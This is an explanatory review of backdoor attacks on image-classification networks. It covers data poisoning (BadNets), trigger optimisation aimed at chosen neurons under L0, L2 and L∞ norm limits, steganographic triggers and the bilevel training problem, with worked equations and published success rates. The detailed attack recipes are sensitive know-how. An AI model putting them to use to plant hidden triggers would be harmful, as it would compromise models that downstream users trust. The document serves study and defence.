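# Backdoor triggers optimised under norm limits and bilevel objectives in neural networks

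## What is a backdoor trigger, and how is its size measured?

A backdoor, which some authors call a trojan, is behaviour hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern. The trigger is that pattern, or more generally the change to the input that activates the backdoor. In image classification, where researchers have done most of this work, a backdoored model labels ordinary pictures about as well as a normally trained one. When a picture carries the trigger, the model gives it the label chosen by the attacker, called the target class.

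An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor through any outside source that people use to build a model. Training a large network takes costly hardware and a lot of data, so many users have a cloud service do the training, download a network that someone else has trained, or gather their data from public sources. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this material.

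The earliest triggers were plainly visible stickers and patches. Researchers have since learned to compute triggers that are hard to notice, usually by limiting how much the trigger may change an image's pixel values. The changes a limit allows depend on how their size is measured.

### Inside an image classifier

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, are 32 × 32 pixels, so each consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The classifier receives these values as a single list, or vector, *x*.

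The network transforms this vector layer by layer. A layer consists of units called neurons, and the outputs of the neurons are their activations. If *a*ᵢ₋₁ is the vector of activations from the layer before, layer *i* computes

*a*ᵢ = φ(*W*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

where the weights *W*ᵢ and the biases *b*ᵢ are numbers that training sets, and φ is a simple non-linear function, commonly one that turns negative entries into zero. The last layer of neurons before the output is the penultimate layer. From its activations the final layer computes one score per class, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training looks for weights and biases that make the loss small, the loss being a measure of how far the predictions lie from the correct labels.

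Most image networks also contain convolutional layers. Each neuron in such a layer depends on only a small region of the previous layer. All the neurons in one channel share the same weights, so the channel responds to one kind of local feature, such as an edge, wherever it occurs in the image. By the penultimate layer, the network has condensed the image into a few hundred or a few thousand activations. Researchers call the space of these activations feature space, and two images that are close together in it tend to get the same label even if their pixels differ a lot.

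### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented the first backdoors in image classifiers. The attacker copies some training images, stamps a fixed pattern on the copies, relabels them as the target class and trains the network on the enlarged set. Because training strengthens features that predict the label, and every stamped image has the target label, the network learns to associate the pattern with the target class.

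Two networks side by side could produce the same behaviour if one read the image, the other looked for the pattern, and an added component overrode the first whenever the second found the pattern. But an attacker who must deliver a network of the user's own design cannot add parts to it. It was unclear whether a standard network could do both jobs with only its weights changed.

The attack worked well on handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues used a small network that classified 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of images stamped with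 the trigger. The attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set.

Traffic signs were a harder test because they appear at many sizes and angles. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoored detectors classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

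They then found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. This concentration helped the backdoor survive retraining. When they kept the convolutional layers of the US network and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the network might, the new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before retraining lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

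### Judging an attack

Papers on backdoors report three numbers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives standard definitions of them. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

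Clean accuracy matters because the victim can check it. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, the user holds back some test data and rejects any model that falls below a required accuracy. A backdoored model passes because the held-back data contain no triggers. However, average accuracy can hide damage to a single class. With the bomb as trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, while accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately would have had reason to question the model.

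Attack success rates and poisoning rates also need careful reading. If the test set includes images that already belong to the target class, a model without a backdoor will assign most of them to that class too. With ten equally common classes, this alone produces an apparent success rate of about 10%. Poisoning rates are not all calculated from the same total. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 20%, but this is a share of the target-class images only. It equals 2% of the whole training set with ten equal classes, and about 0.1% with the 196 classes of their car dataset. The rates that attackers need also vary widely. Reese and colleagues cite one attack, on a recommender system built on a language model, that succeeded with 1% of the data, and others that needed as little as 0.005%.

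### What the attacker can reach

How much an attacker can do depends on which part of the process they can access. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) distinguishes between poisoning the training data, controlling the training process, and modifying the weights directly.

An attacker who can change only the data is the most constrained. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who may change a third-party dataset at will before releasing it but knows neither the architecture nor the loss function of the model that the victim will train. The attacker therefore has to guess what that model will learn from the altered images. Some attackers cannot control the labels either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST,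 gives the example of malware classification, where anyone may submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software supplies the labels. An attack that leaves the labels of the altered examples correct is called a clean-label attack, and it typically needs more altered examples to succeed.

An attacker who controls training and hands over a finished model has far more freedom. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* can add any data and change settings such as the learning rate, provided the result has the agreed architecture and passes the accuracy check. Such an attacker can also change the training objective, for instance so that triggered and clean images produce similar activations.

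An attacker can insert a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the network's weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) and kept the attack success rate above 96% on four datasets and four architectures. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that flip individual bits of a model in computer memory. The programme report by Reese and colleagues describes a rarer method, in which the attacker tampers with the architecture, for example by supplying a malicious activation function.

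These assumptions limit where a result applies. A trigger that works when the attacker trains the model may fail when the attacker can only add images to a dataset that someone else trains on. The assumptions also determine what a defender can inspect, since a buyer of a finished model usually does not have its training data. Differing assumptions also make defences hard to compare. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, follows no single threat model in its experiments because the defences rest on different assumptions.

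### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is also an altered input that produces a wrong label, often through a change too faint to see, but the attacker doesn't alter the model. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) formalise this difference in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*. In an adversarial attack, the attacker looks for a small change ε to an image *x* such that a fixed classifier *h* gives *x* + ε a wrong label. A backdoor attacker replaces *h* with a retrained classifier *h*\*, which gives ordinary images their correct labels and gives every image with the trigger the target label *t*.

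An adversarial attack happens entirely after training, and its pattern has to exploit weaknesses the model already has. A backdoor attacker must interfere twice, first to make the model respond to the trigger and later to put the trigger on an input, but can choose almost any pattern, including an innocent-looking sticker. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because classifiers are meant to treat inputs with a certain property in a special way.

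In practice, a backdoor trigger can also be an adversarial perturbation. Xu and Koffas, for example, start from an adversarial perturbation and then train the model to respond to it as a trigger, so part of its effect on the label may not come from the backdoor. A high success rate for a computed trigger is therefore hard to interpret without testing the same triggered images on an honestly trained model. Gu and colleagues ran this test for a backdoor meant to make a network misclassify any traffic sign as a random wrong one. Their trigger, a yellow square, cut the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. It cut the backdoored network's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most of that drop.

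### Measuring the change

Let δ be the triggered image minus the original, so that for a 32 × 32 colour image δ is a list of 3,072 differences. An L*p* norm condenses this list into one number. Four versions matter here:

- L0 is the number of entries of δ that are not zero. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, because doubling the change does not double it.)
- L1 is the sum of the absolute values, Σ|δᵢ|.
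- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest single absolute value, max|δᵢ|.

Suppose that one trigger is a patch of nine pixels, 3 × 3, which moves each of its 27 values by 0.8. Another trigger moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps on the original scale. (The example assumes that no value starts so close to 0 or 1 that the shift would push it out of range.)

| Measure | Nine-pixel patch | Faint shift everywhere | Smaller change |
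|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 27 | 3,072 | patch |
| L1 | 27 × 0.8 = 21.6 | 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96 | patch |
| L2 | √27 × 0.8 ≈ 4.2 | √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7 | faint shift |
| L∞ | 0.8 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | faint shift |

The patch is smaller than the faint shift under L1 but larger under L2, because L2 squares each difference before adding. The patch changes each value it touches about 25 times as much as the shift does, but it touches about 114 times fewer values, so its L1 sum is lower. Squaring raises the factor of 25 to about 650, which outweighs the 114. Low values of *p* thus give smaller sizes to triggers that alter few pixels strongly, and high values give smaller sizes to triggers that alter many pixels slightly. An attacker working under an L0 limit will end up with something like a sticker, and one working under an L∞ limit with something like faint noise across the whole image.

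The L2 norm also grows with the number of values changed. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger photographs, the same shift of 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 12, while the nine-pixel patch stays at 4.2. From about 77 × 77 pixels upward, the patch is the smaller change by L2 as well. An L2 limit therefore means little without the image size, whereas an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight steps on an image of any size.

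None of the four measures accounts for where in the picture the changes fall. A grey smudge has the same norm on a patterned carpet as on a forehead, where it is easier to see. Large changes in pixel values can also be hard to notice. The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a slight, smooth distortion of the whole image, which moves existing pixels without adding new content. Even a small shift along a sharp edge can change individual pixel values a great deal, but people are poor at noticing it. For this reason, some researchers also report perceptual similarity scores, which aim to predict how alike two images look to a person.

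### Why faintness matters to a defender

A defender may notice a visible trigger just by looking at the training data or at an input to the working system. Li and colleagues point out that if a dishonest cloud provider's customer spots a strange pattern, the customer may audit the model, repair it or end the contract. The attacker prevents this by using a faint trigger.

Nguyen and Tran tested how often people miss triggers by training 40 participants to recognise backdoored images and then asking them to judge whether pictures were genuine. The participants mistook 38.6% of warped images for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of images with patches and 1.4% of images with blended-in patterns. Spreading a pattern over the whole image therefore did not in itself make it harder to notice, and the participants still caught most of the warped images.

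The trigger of Xiang and colleagues did better. They placed it in the internal representation of an image generator and limited its L∞ norm there, so that the generator blended it into the finished picture. Twenty participants, briefed on what triggers usually look like, tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, close to the 80% expected from random guessing. Xiang and colleagues note that flaws in generated images make a trigger harder to identify, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

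A poisoned dataset can look suspicious even when the trigger is invisible. If the attacker has relabelled the images, as in *BadNets*, a reviewer may notice an ordinary-looking stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label attacks avoid this by keeping the labels correct, so when the trigger is also faint, the reviewer sees only plausible images with correct labels. A customer who receives only the finished model has no training images to examine and depends on methods that test the model itself.

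## How is a faint trigger made to excite a chosen neuron?

In *BadNets*, the attacker first chooses a pattern, and the network learns to respond to it during training. An attacker who already has a trained network can instead search for an input pattern that strongly activates a chosen neuron, use that pattern as the trigger, and retrain the network until high activation of that neuron leads to the target class. The earliest version of this attack produced visible patches. A later version added a penalty on the pattern's magnitude, which lets the attacker spread a faint trigger over the whole image.

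### The Trojaning attack

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who downloads a published model and republishes an altered copy. The attacker can read and change every weight but has none of the training data. Their main example was VGG-FACE, a 38-layer face recognition network, which they altered so that it identified faces with the trigger as one particular actor.

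The attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker picks a neuron in an inner layer and a mask, the region of the image that the trigger may occupy, such as a square or the outline of a logo. The pixels inside the mask start at random values and the rest of the input is zero. The attacker sets a target value for the neuron and defines a loss, the squared difference between the target and the neuron's current activation. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and each step of gradient descent moves the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Multiplying the gradient by the mask (1 inside, 0 outside) keeps everything outside the region at zero. In one example, the target was 100 and the finished pattern raised the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, which was enough.

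The second stage generates substitute training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts from an average of many faces and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network assigns it to that person with high confidence. The resulting images mostly look nothing like the person, but they can replace real photographs in retraining.

In the third stage, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. The training data includes each substitute image twice, once without the trigger and labelled correctly, and once with the trigger and the target label. Retraining strengthens the path from the neuron to the target class. It also weakens other connections to that class, because otherwise the stronger path would make the network assign ordinary faces to it.

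Liu and colleagues had tried simpler designs. An arbitrary logo tends to affect many neurons slightly, so retraining has to enlarge many weights before the network responds to the logo, and this damages performance on ordinary images. When they strengthened the neurons most responsive to a given logo, the network reached only 65% accuracy on clean faces and 64% on stamped ones. Gu and colleagues had no such trouble with arbitrary patterns, but their attacker had the real training data and trained the whole network. Liu and colleagues also tried exciting the target class's output neuron directly, which leaves no later layers to retrain. That trigger succeeded on only 18.7% of stamped faces from the original dataset, compared with 100% for a trigger computed for an inner neuron, with clean accuracy at 78.0% in both cases.

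The patches were easy to see, and fading them weakened the attack. An opaque patch succeeded on 98.8% of faces from the original dataset, but success fell to 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%. A watermark covering the whole image succeeded on 59.1% of these faces, compared with 95.5% for a compact logo. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each small region and so tend to discard a thinly spread signal.

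### Adding a penalty on size

Li and colleagues made the size of the trigger part of the optimisation instead of fading a finished patch. Their trigger is a noise pattern α as large as the image. It starts as random noise α₀, and the attacker then looks for the α that minimises

θ‖A(α)[I] − c·A(α₀)[I]‖₂ + λ‖α‖p

The symbols have these meanings:

- A(α) is the list of activations in the penultimate layer when the network receives the noise α as its input.
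- I is the set of neurons that the attacker wants to excite, so A(α)[I] contains only their activations. These are the anchor neurons.
- A(α₀)[I] contains the activations of the same neurons for the starting noise.
- c is the factor by which the attacker wants to multiply those activations. Li and colleagues use 10.
- ‖α‖p is the size of the noise under the chosen norm: L2, L0 or L∞.
- θ and λ are weights that set how much each of the two terms counts.

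Suppose the only anchor neuron has an activation of 0.3 for the starting noise. The target is then 3. If the current noise gives an activation of 1.1, the first term is θ × 1.9, and it falls as the activation approaches 3. The second term falls as the noise gets smaller.

During this search, the attacker feeds the network the noise alone, without adding it to a photograph. Because the network is nonlinear, a pattern that excites a neuron on its own may not excite it when added to a photograph. Li and colleagues checked this only in networks they had already retrained.

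Once the trigger is ready, the attacker adds it to randomly chosen training images of any class, as in *BadNets*, and retrains the network on the poisoned data. With 5% of the images poisoned, retraining took five passes through the data. Li and colleagues write that the attacker could use substitute images, like those of Liu and colleagues, instead of the original training set, but the procedure Li and colleagues describe uses images from the original set. They also present the whole attack as a bilevel problem, although the trigger is fixed before retraining begins.

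### Choosing the anchor neuron

The two attacks choose neurons by different rules. Liu and colleagues found that some neurons barely respond however long the optimisation runs, so they choose the neuron whose incoming weights from the previous layer have the largest sum of absolute values. This rule favours neurons whose activation the input can easily change.

Li and colleagues look at the outgoing weights, which determine how much a neuron matters to the target class. In their notation, the final layer computes the score of target class *t* as

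score(t) = (1/N) Σ Aₙ·Wₙ,ₜ + bₜ

where *N* is the number of neurons in the penultimate layer, Aₙ is the activation of neuron *n*, Wₙ,ₜ is its weight to the target class and bₜ is a constant. Raising a neuron's activation by 1 therefore raises the target score by Wₙ,ₜ/N. If three neurons have weights of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 to the target class, the first gives the greatest rise per unit of activation, and raising the third would lower the score. Li and colleagues sort the neurons by this weight and take the top one.

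A neuron with a large weight to the target class may still be hard for the noise to excite. It may also have a large weight to another class, so exciting it raises both scores and hardly separates them. Retraining can correct this overlap by changing the final weights, but the difficulty of exciting the neuron limits what the optimisation can achieve.

More anchors would give a stronger combined effect, but it is hard to raise many activations at once by adjusting the same pixels. Li and colleagues found one anchor sufficient, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' face recognition results. Their attack succeeded on 86.8% of faces from the original dataset with one neuron, 81.3% with two and 53.4% with every neuron in the layer.

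The later attack in *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) uses several neurons and selects them by a third rule. It ranks neurons by how strongly the network's loss responds to a small change in the weight connecting each neuron to the target class, then computes a patch that drives the top-ranked neurons towards an activation of 10. The attacker works out new values for the selected final-layer weights and installs them by flipping bits in the computer's memory, instead of retraining the network on poisoned images.

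### Raising the activation, then shrinking the noise

The objective's two terms conflict because raising the activation tends to make the noise larger, and shrinking the noise tends to lower the activation.

The same conflict arises with adversarial examples. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) minimise the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for missing the desired label. On handwritten digits, the search rarely succeeded when that weight was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest weight that still works.

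Li and colleagues instead change the balance partway through. In the first phase, which lasts 2,000 steps, the activation term dominates and the noise can grow. In their L2 experiments on CIFAR-10, the activation was already rising very slowly after 1,000 steps. In the second phase, they reduce θ to a small value such as 0.001, so the penalty dominates and the noise shrinks. They also gradually reduce the step size so that shrinking the noise does not destroy the activation gained earlier.

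The search ends when the norm reaches a preset threshold. A lower threshold gives a fainter trigger but leaves less activation, which makes the backdoor harder for the network to learn. Finally, the smooth function tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, brings every entry of the noise into the valid range of pixel values. The result is only a local optimum, so no small adjustment improves it, but a very different pattern might be better.

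### How the norm shapes the trigger

A single linear neuron shows why the three norms produce different triggers. Suppose the neuron has three inputs with weights (3, −2, 1) and the attacker needs to raise its activation by 6. A change δ raises the activation by 3δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃. Many changes raise it by exactly 6, and which of them is smallest depends on the norm.

| Norm to minimise | Smallest change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
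|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1.29, −0.86, 0.43) | 3 | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| L0 | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under L2, the best change is proportional to the weights. The squares of the weights add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the change is 6/14 × (3, −2, 1). Every input moves, but those whose weights are larger in absolute value move further.

Under L∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker can move the other inputs just as far without increasing the norm. If no input moves by more than *m*, the activation rises by at most 3*m* + 2*m* + *m* = 6*m*, so *m* must be at least 1. A value of *m* = 1 works only if every input moves by the full amount in the direction of its weight's sign. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives general formulas for both cases and uses them to find the smallest change that carries an input across a linear classifier's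 boundary.

Under L0, changing one input is enough. The changes (0, −3, 0) and (0, 0, 6) would also work, since L0 counts only how many inputs change, but using the input with the largest weight keeps the single change smallest. The permitted range of pixel values can rule out changing only one input. If no input could move by more than 1.5, the first would contribute only 4.5 and the attacker would need to change a second. If the limit were 1, the attacker would need to change all three, and the L0 and L∞ solutions would be the same.

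The example also allows negative changes, whereas Li and colleagues finally confine the noise itself to values from 0 to 255. If δ cannot be negative, the attacker cannot use the second input, because its weight is negative. The smallest changes are then (1.8, 0, 0.6) under L2 and (1.5, 0, 1.5) under L∞.

An L∞ limit is much less restrictive when a neuron has thousands of inputs. If a linear neuron is connected to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by weights of size 0.01, moving each value by 8/255 in the right direction raises the activation by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. Moving a single value across its entire range raises it by only 0.01. A deep network is not linear, but it behaves approximately linearly for small enough changes around a given input. Faint noise can therefore have a large effect inside the network if its many small changes all move an activation in the same direction.

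### Computing the three variants

The L2 variant is the simplest because gradient descent can minimise the norm directly. The penalty shrinks each entry of the noise in proportion to its size, and the activation term counteracts this most at the pixels that most affect the anchor neuron.

L0 needs a different procedure. The count of altered pixels stays the same when an altered pixel moves slightly, so its gradient gives no indication of which pixels to give up. Li and colleagues adapt a method of elimination from Carlini and Wagner. The search starts with every pixel available and raises the activation by gradient descent. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel, removes the least useful pixel from the available set, and starts again with the rest. (Read literally, the formula in both papers selects the most negative product,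 which would belong to the most useful pixel. The explanations that go with it make clear that they intend the opposite.)

For the linear neuron, the first round gives the L2 solution, in which the three inputs contribute 3.86, 1.71 and 0.43 of the required 6. The process removes the third input because it contributes least. The best change using the other two is (1.38, −0.92), with contributions of 4.15 and 1.85, so the process removes the second input next, leaving (2, 0, 0). On a 32 × 32 image, the same process needs about a thousand rounds to reach five pixels. Li and colleagues count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, so their L0 figures can be as little as a third of a count of individual values.

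Elimination never reconsiders a pixel it has removed, so it may miss the smallest possible set. Estimating each pixel's contribution still helps keep the set small. When Carlini and Wagner instead removed the pixel that had changed least, their adversarial examples had an L0 size 1.5 times as large.

With L∞, gradient descent fails for another reason. The norm depends only on the largest entry of the noise. If the two largest entries are 0.50 and 0.49, the penalty lowers the first while the second can still grow. Once the second is larger, the penalty switches to it and the first grows again. The search can alternate between the two without making progress.

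The solution, also from Carlini and Wagner, is to replace the norm with a ceiling ϱ and penalise every entry above it:

λ Σ (αᵢ − ϱ)⁺

Here (αᵢ − ϱ)⁺ is the amount by which entry *i* exceeds the ceiling, or zero if it does not. All the large entries now come down together. The ceiling starts at 1, and whenever every entry is below it, the attacker multiplies it by 0.9 and continues. After 22 reductions, the ceiling is below 0.1.

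For the linear neuron, lowering a ceiling on the size of each change gradually turns the L2 solution into the L∞ one. At a ceiling of 1.2, the first input can no longer move by 1.29, so the other two make up the difference, and the L2-smallest change is (1.2, −0.96, 0.48). At a ceiling of 1, the only solution is (1, −1, 1), and below 1 there is none. Li and colleagues report that in a real network, even with the ceiling, the search got stuck oscillating when the L∞ norm was below 0.6. This is hard to reconcile with the triggers of norm 0.1 that they use elsewhere in the paper.

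### Does the activation explain the success?

Li and colleagues compared the optimised triggers with a Trojaning patch. They recorded the anchor neuron's activation at the start and end of the search, and the attack success rate after retraining with 5% poisoned data.

| Trigger | Initial activation | Final activation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaning patch | 0.3251 | 0.5425 | 100% |
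| L2 | 1.0908 | 3.4893 | 96.44% |
| L∞ | 0.0132 | 0.2189 | 99.50% |
| L0 | 0.3011 | 1.0912 | 99.77% |

Li and colleagues then added triggers to 10,000 test images and measured the average activation of the selected neuron in the backdoored networks. It rose from 0.2188 to 0.6288 with the L2 trigger, from 0.3078 to 0.9911 with L0 and from 0.1975 to 0.7163 with L∞. The neuron responded about three times as strongly to images with the trigger, even though the search had used noise alone. They conclude that the attack succeeds because of the raised activation, not the trigger itself.

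The measurements in the table give no sign that higher activation makes a trigger more successful. The trigger with the highest final activation has the lowest success rate, and the Trojaning patch has the highest success rate although it raised its neuron's activation by the smallest factor, about 1.7. However, four triggers with different starting points are too few to show that activation is irrelevant.

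The averages over test images have a different weakness, because they come from networks already trained to respond to the trigger. The final layer receives only the penultimate layer's activations, so any trigger that changes the label must change some of them, whether or not the attacker optimised it to do so. Retraining may also have strengthened the anchor neuron's response. Measuring the same neuron before retraining would have separated the trigger's own effect from that of retraining, and measuring its neighbours would have shown whether the trigger excited it more than them. The triggers were also larger than the paper's stated normal ranges, with an L2 norm of 20 (normally 1 to 10) and an L0 size of 25 (normally 1 to 5).

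A direct test of whether the attack needs the anchor neuron would be to hold that neuron at its ordinary value while the backdoored network processes images with the trigger. If the attack then failed, the neuron would be necessary to it. Retraining the network with random noise of the same norm in place of the optimised trigger would show whether the optimisation helped. Li and colleagues report neither experiment.

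Experiments on other backdoors have intervened on neurons in this way. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), removing neurons that were inactive on clean images sharply reduced attack success once enough of them were gone. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) reports that slightly altering the neurons of backdoored networks made them misclassify images, mostly as the target class, without any trigger. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) finds, by removing one filter (the weights that produce one channel) at a time, that some filters serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification. Specific neurons can therefore carry a backdoor, which makes the explanation of Li and colleagues plausible, but none of these experiments tested their anchor neuron.

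In the closest comparison, from the Trojaning attack, Liu and colleagues computed one trigger for a neuron picked by their rule and another for a randomly picked neuron. The first trigger raised its neuron's activation from 0 to 107.06, while the second left its neuron at 0. After retraining, the first trigger succeeded on 91.6% of faces from the original dataset and the second on 47.4%. Clean accuracy was also higher with the first, at 71.7% against 57.3%. On faces from an outside dataset, however, the first succeeded 100% of the time and the second 99.7%, even though the second did not excite its neuron. Excitation seems to have helped mainly where the trigger had to override an identity that the network had already learned. But the comparison included only one neuron of each kind, so other differences between the two triggers could be responsible.

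The other attack in the paper by Li and colleagues works without a chosen neuron. It hides a text in the lowest bits of the pixel values. The value 138 is 10001010 in binary, and changing its last bit to 1 gives 139, a difference nobody can see. The trigger is the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which makes 4,000 bits. On a 32 × 32 colour image, the first 3,072 bits replace the lowest bit of every value and the rest go into the second-lowest bits. The network learns to recognise the trigger through retraining alone, and on three pairs of traffic-sign classes the attack succeeded between 92.6% and 98.9% of the time. Learning can be slow, however: a text of 200 characters took 300 passes through the data, whereas one of 600 characters took 11. The optimised triggers needed only a few passes in some of the experiments, so exciting a neuron in advance may make a backdoor quicker to learn without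 being necessary.

Later work suggests that focusing on a single neuron is too narrow. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) subtract a network's average activations on clean images from its average activations on triggered ones. The difference is a direction in feature space, usually involving many neurons, and moving activations along it raises the target class's score far more than the other classes' scores. They then compute new patterns that push activations in the same direction, and these also produce the target label without resembling the original trigger. This supports the part of Li and colleagues' claim that internal activations matter more than the pixel pattern. The evidence is not conclusive, because the search for new patterns also rewards the target label directly, and an ordinary adversarial attack aimed at that label did about as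 well.

The final layer sums weighted activations just as the linear neuron sums weighted inputs, so small rises in many activations can lift the target score as much as a large rise in one. Attackers can aim for this combined shift with the same kind of two-part objective. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) optimises a trigger to move a network's activations along a chosen direction, with an L2 penalty to keep the change to the image small.

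## What is the bilevel problem, and how much of it do attackers solve?

The attacks on chosen neurons optimise a trigger for a network and then retrain that network, which changes the weights the trigger was optimised for. Ideally, the attacker would choose the trigger that works best after training. But the trained weights depend on the trigger in the training data, so the attacker cannot fix either one before the other. This makes trigger design a bilevel problem, in which the outer objective (how well the trigger works) depends on the solution of an inner optimisation problem (training the network).

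### The nested problem

Let δ be the trigger and *w* the network's weights. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

F(δ, *w*\*(δ)), where *w*\*(δ) minimises G(*w*, δ) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The symbols have these meanings:

- G is the inner objective, the training loss on a dataset in which some images carry the trigger δ.
- *w*\*(δ) is the set of weights that training on this dataset produces.
- F is the outer objective, which is low when the trained network assigns images with the trigger to the target class.
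- ε is the limit on the trigger's norm.

Li and colleagues write their problem in this form, with an outer objective that also includes errors on clean validation images. The outer problem does not have to optimise the trigger. In the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), for example, the bilevel version of backdoor poisoning keeps the trigger fixed and optimises the changes to the training images.

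Each candidate trigger has its own *w*\*(δ), so computing F exactly means training a network for every candidate. *Graph Backdoor* (2020) gives this as the reason an exact solution takes too much computation. If Li and colleagues repeated their five passes of retraining at each of the first 2,000 steps of their search, they would need 10,000 passes through the data. To match a victim who trains from scratch for 80 passes, they would need 160,000. These runs would show the attacker only how well each trigger works. Finding out by trial and error how to improve a trigger would take a further training run at every step for each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image.

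Attackers also cannot solve the bilevel problem exactly, because training a deep network finds weights with a low loss but rarely the lowest possible, and the result varies with the random starting weights and the order of the images. For deep networks, the several attacks that the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes as solving the problem "directly" can only optimise both levels approximately.

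### What the hypergradient adds

Calculus offers a cheaper way to improve the trigger than trial and error. The gradient of the outer loss with respect to the trigger has two parts:

dF/dδ = ∂F/∂δ + (d*w*\*/dδ) · ∂F/∂*w*

The term ∂F/∂δ is the effect on the outer loss of changing the trigger while the trained weights stay the same. The other term is the effect through the weights, because a slightly different trigger in the training data leads to slightly different trained weights. The hypergradient is the sum of the two.

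A model with one weight *w* and a trigger with one value *t* is enough to show the difference. (In the previous section, *t* stood for the target class.) The model's output for the trigger is *wt*, and the attacker wants it to be 1. Training minimises

(*w* − 0.2)² + 4(*wt* − 1)²

The first term represents the clean data, which on their own would give *w* = 0.2. The second represents the poisoned data, which push the output towards 1. The outer loss is (*wt* − 1)². Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

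*w*\* = (0.2 + 4*t*) / (1 + 4*t*²)

At *t* = 0.5, training gives *w* = 1.1. The output is 0.55, a little over halfway to the attacker's goal.

If the weight stays fixed, the gradient of the outer loss is 2*w*(*wt* − 1). This is −0.36 if the attacker uses the original model, with *w* = 0.2, and −0.99 if the attacker trains the model first and then holds it fixed. To include the model's response to the trigger, the attacker also needs the rate at which *w*\* changes with *t*. At *t* = 0.5, *w*\* falls by 0.2 per unit of *t*, because a stronger trigger can produce the same output with a smaller weight and the clean data favour a weight of 0.2. The outer loss changes by −0.45 per unit of *w*, so the response contributes −0.2 × −0.45 = 0.09, and the hypergradient is −0.90.

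| How the attacker computes the gradient | At *t* = 0.5 | At *t* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model frozen | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| Trained model held fixed | −0.99 | −1.43 |
| Model's response included | −0.90 | −2.17 |

The trained weight's response matters more for the fainter trigger, and it works in the opposite direction. At *t* = 0.2 the poisoned data have little influence on the weight. Strengthening the trigger increases that influence, so the trained weight rises with *t*. An attacker who ignores this rise sees only about two-thirds of the benefit of a stronger trigger.

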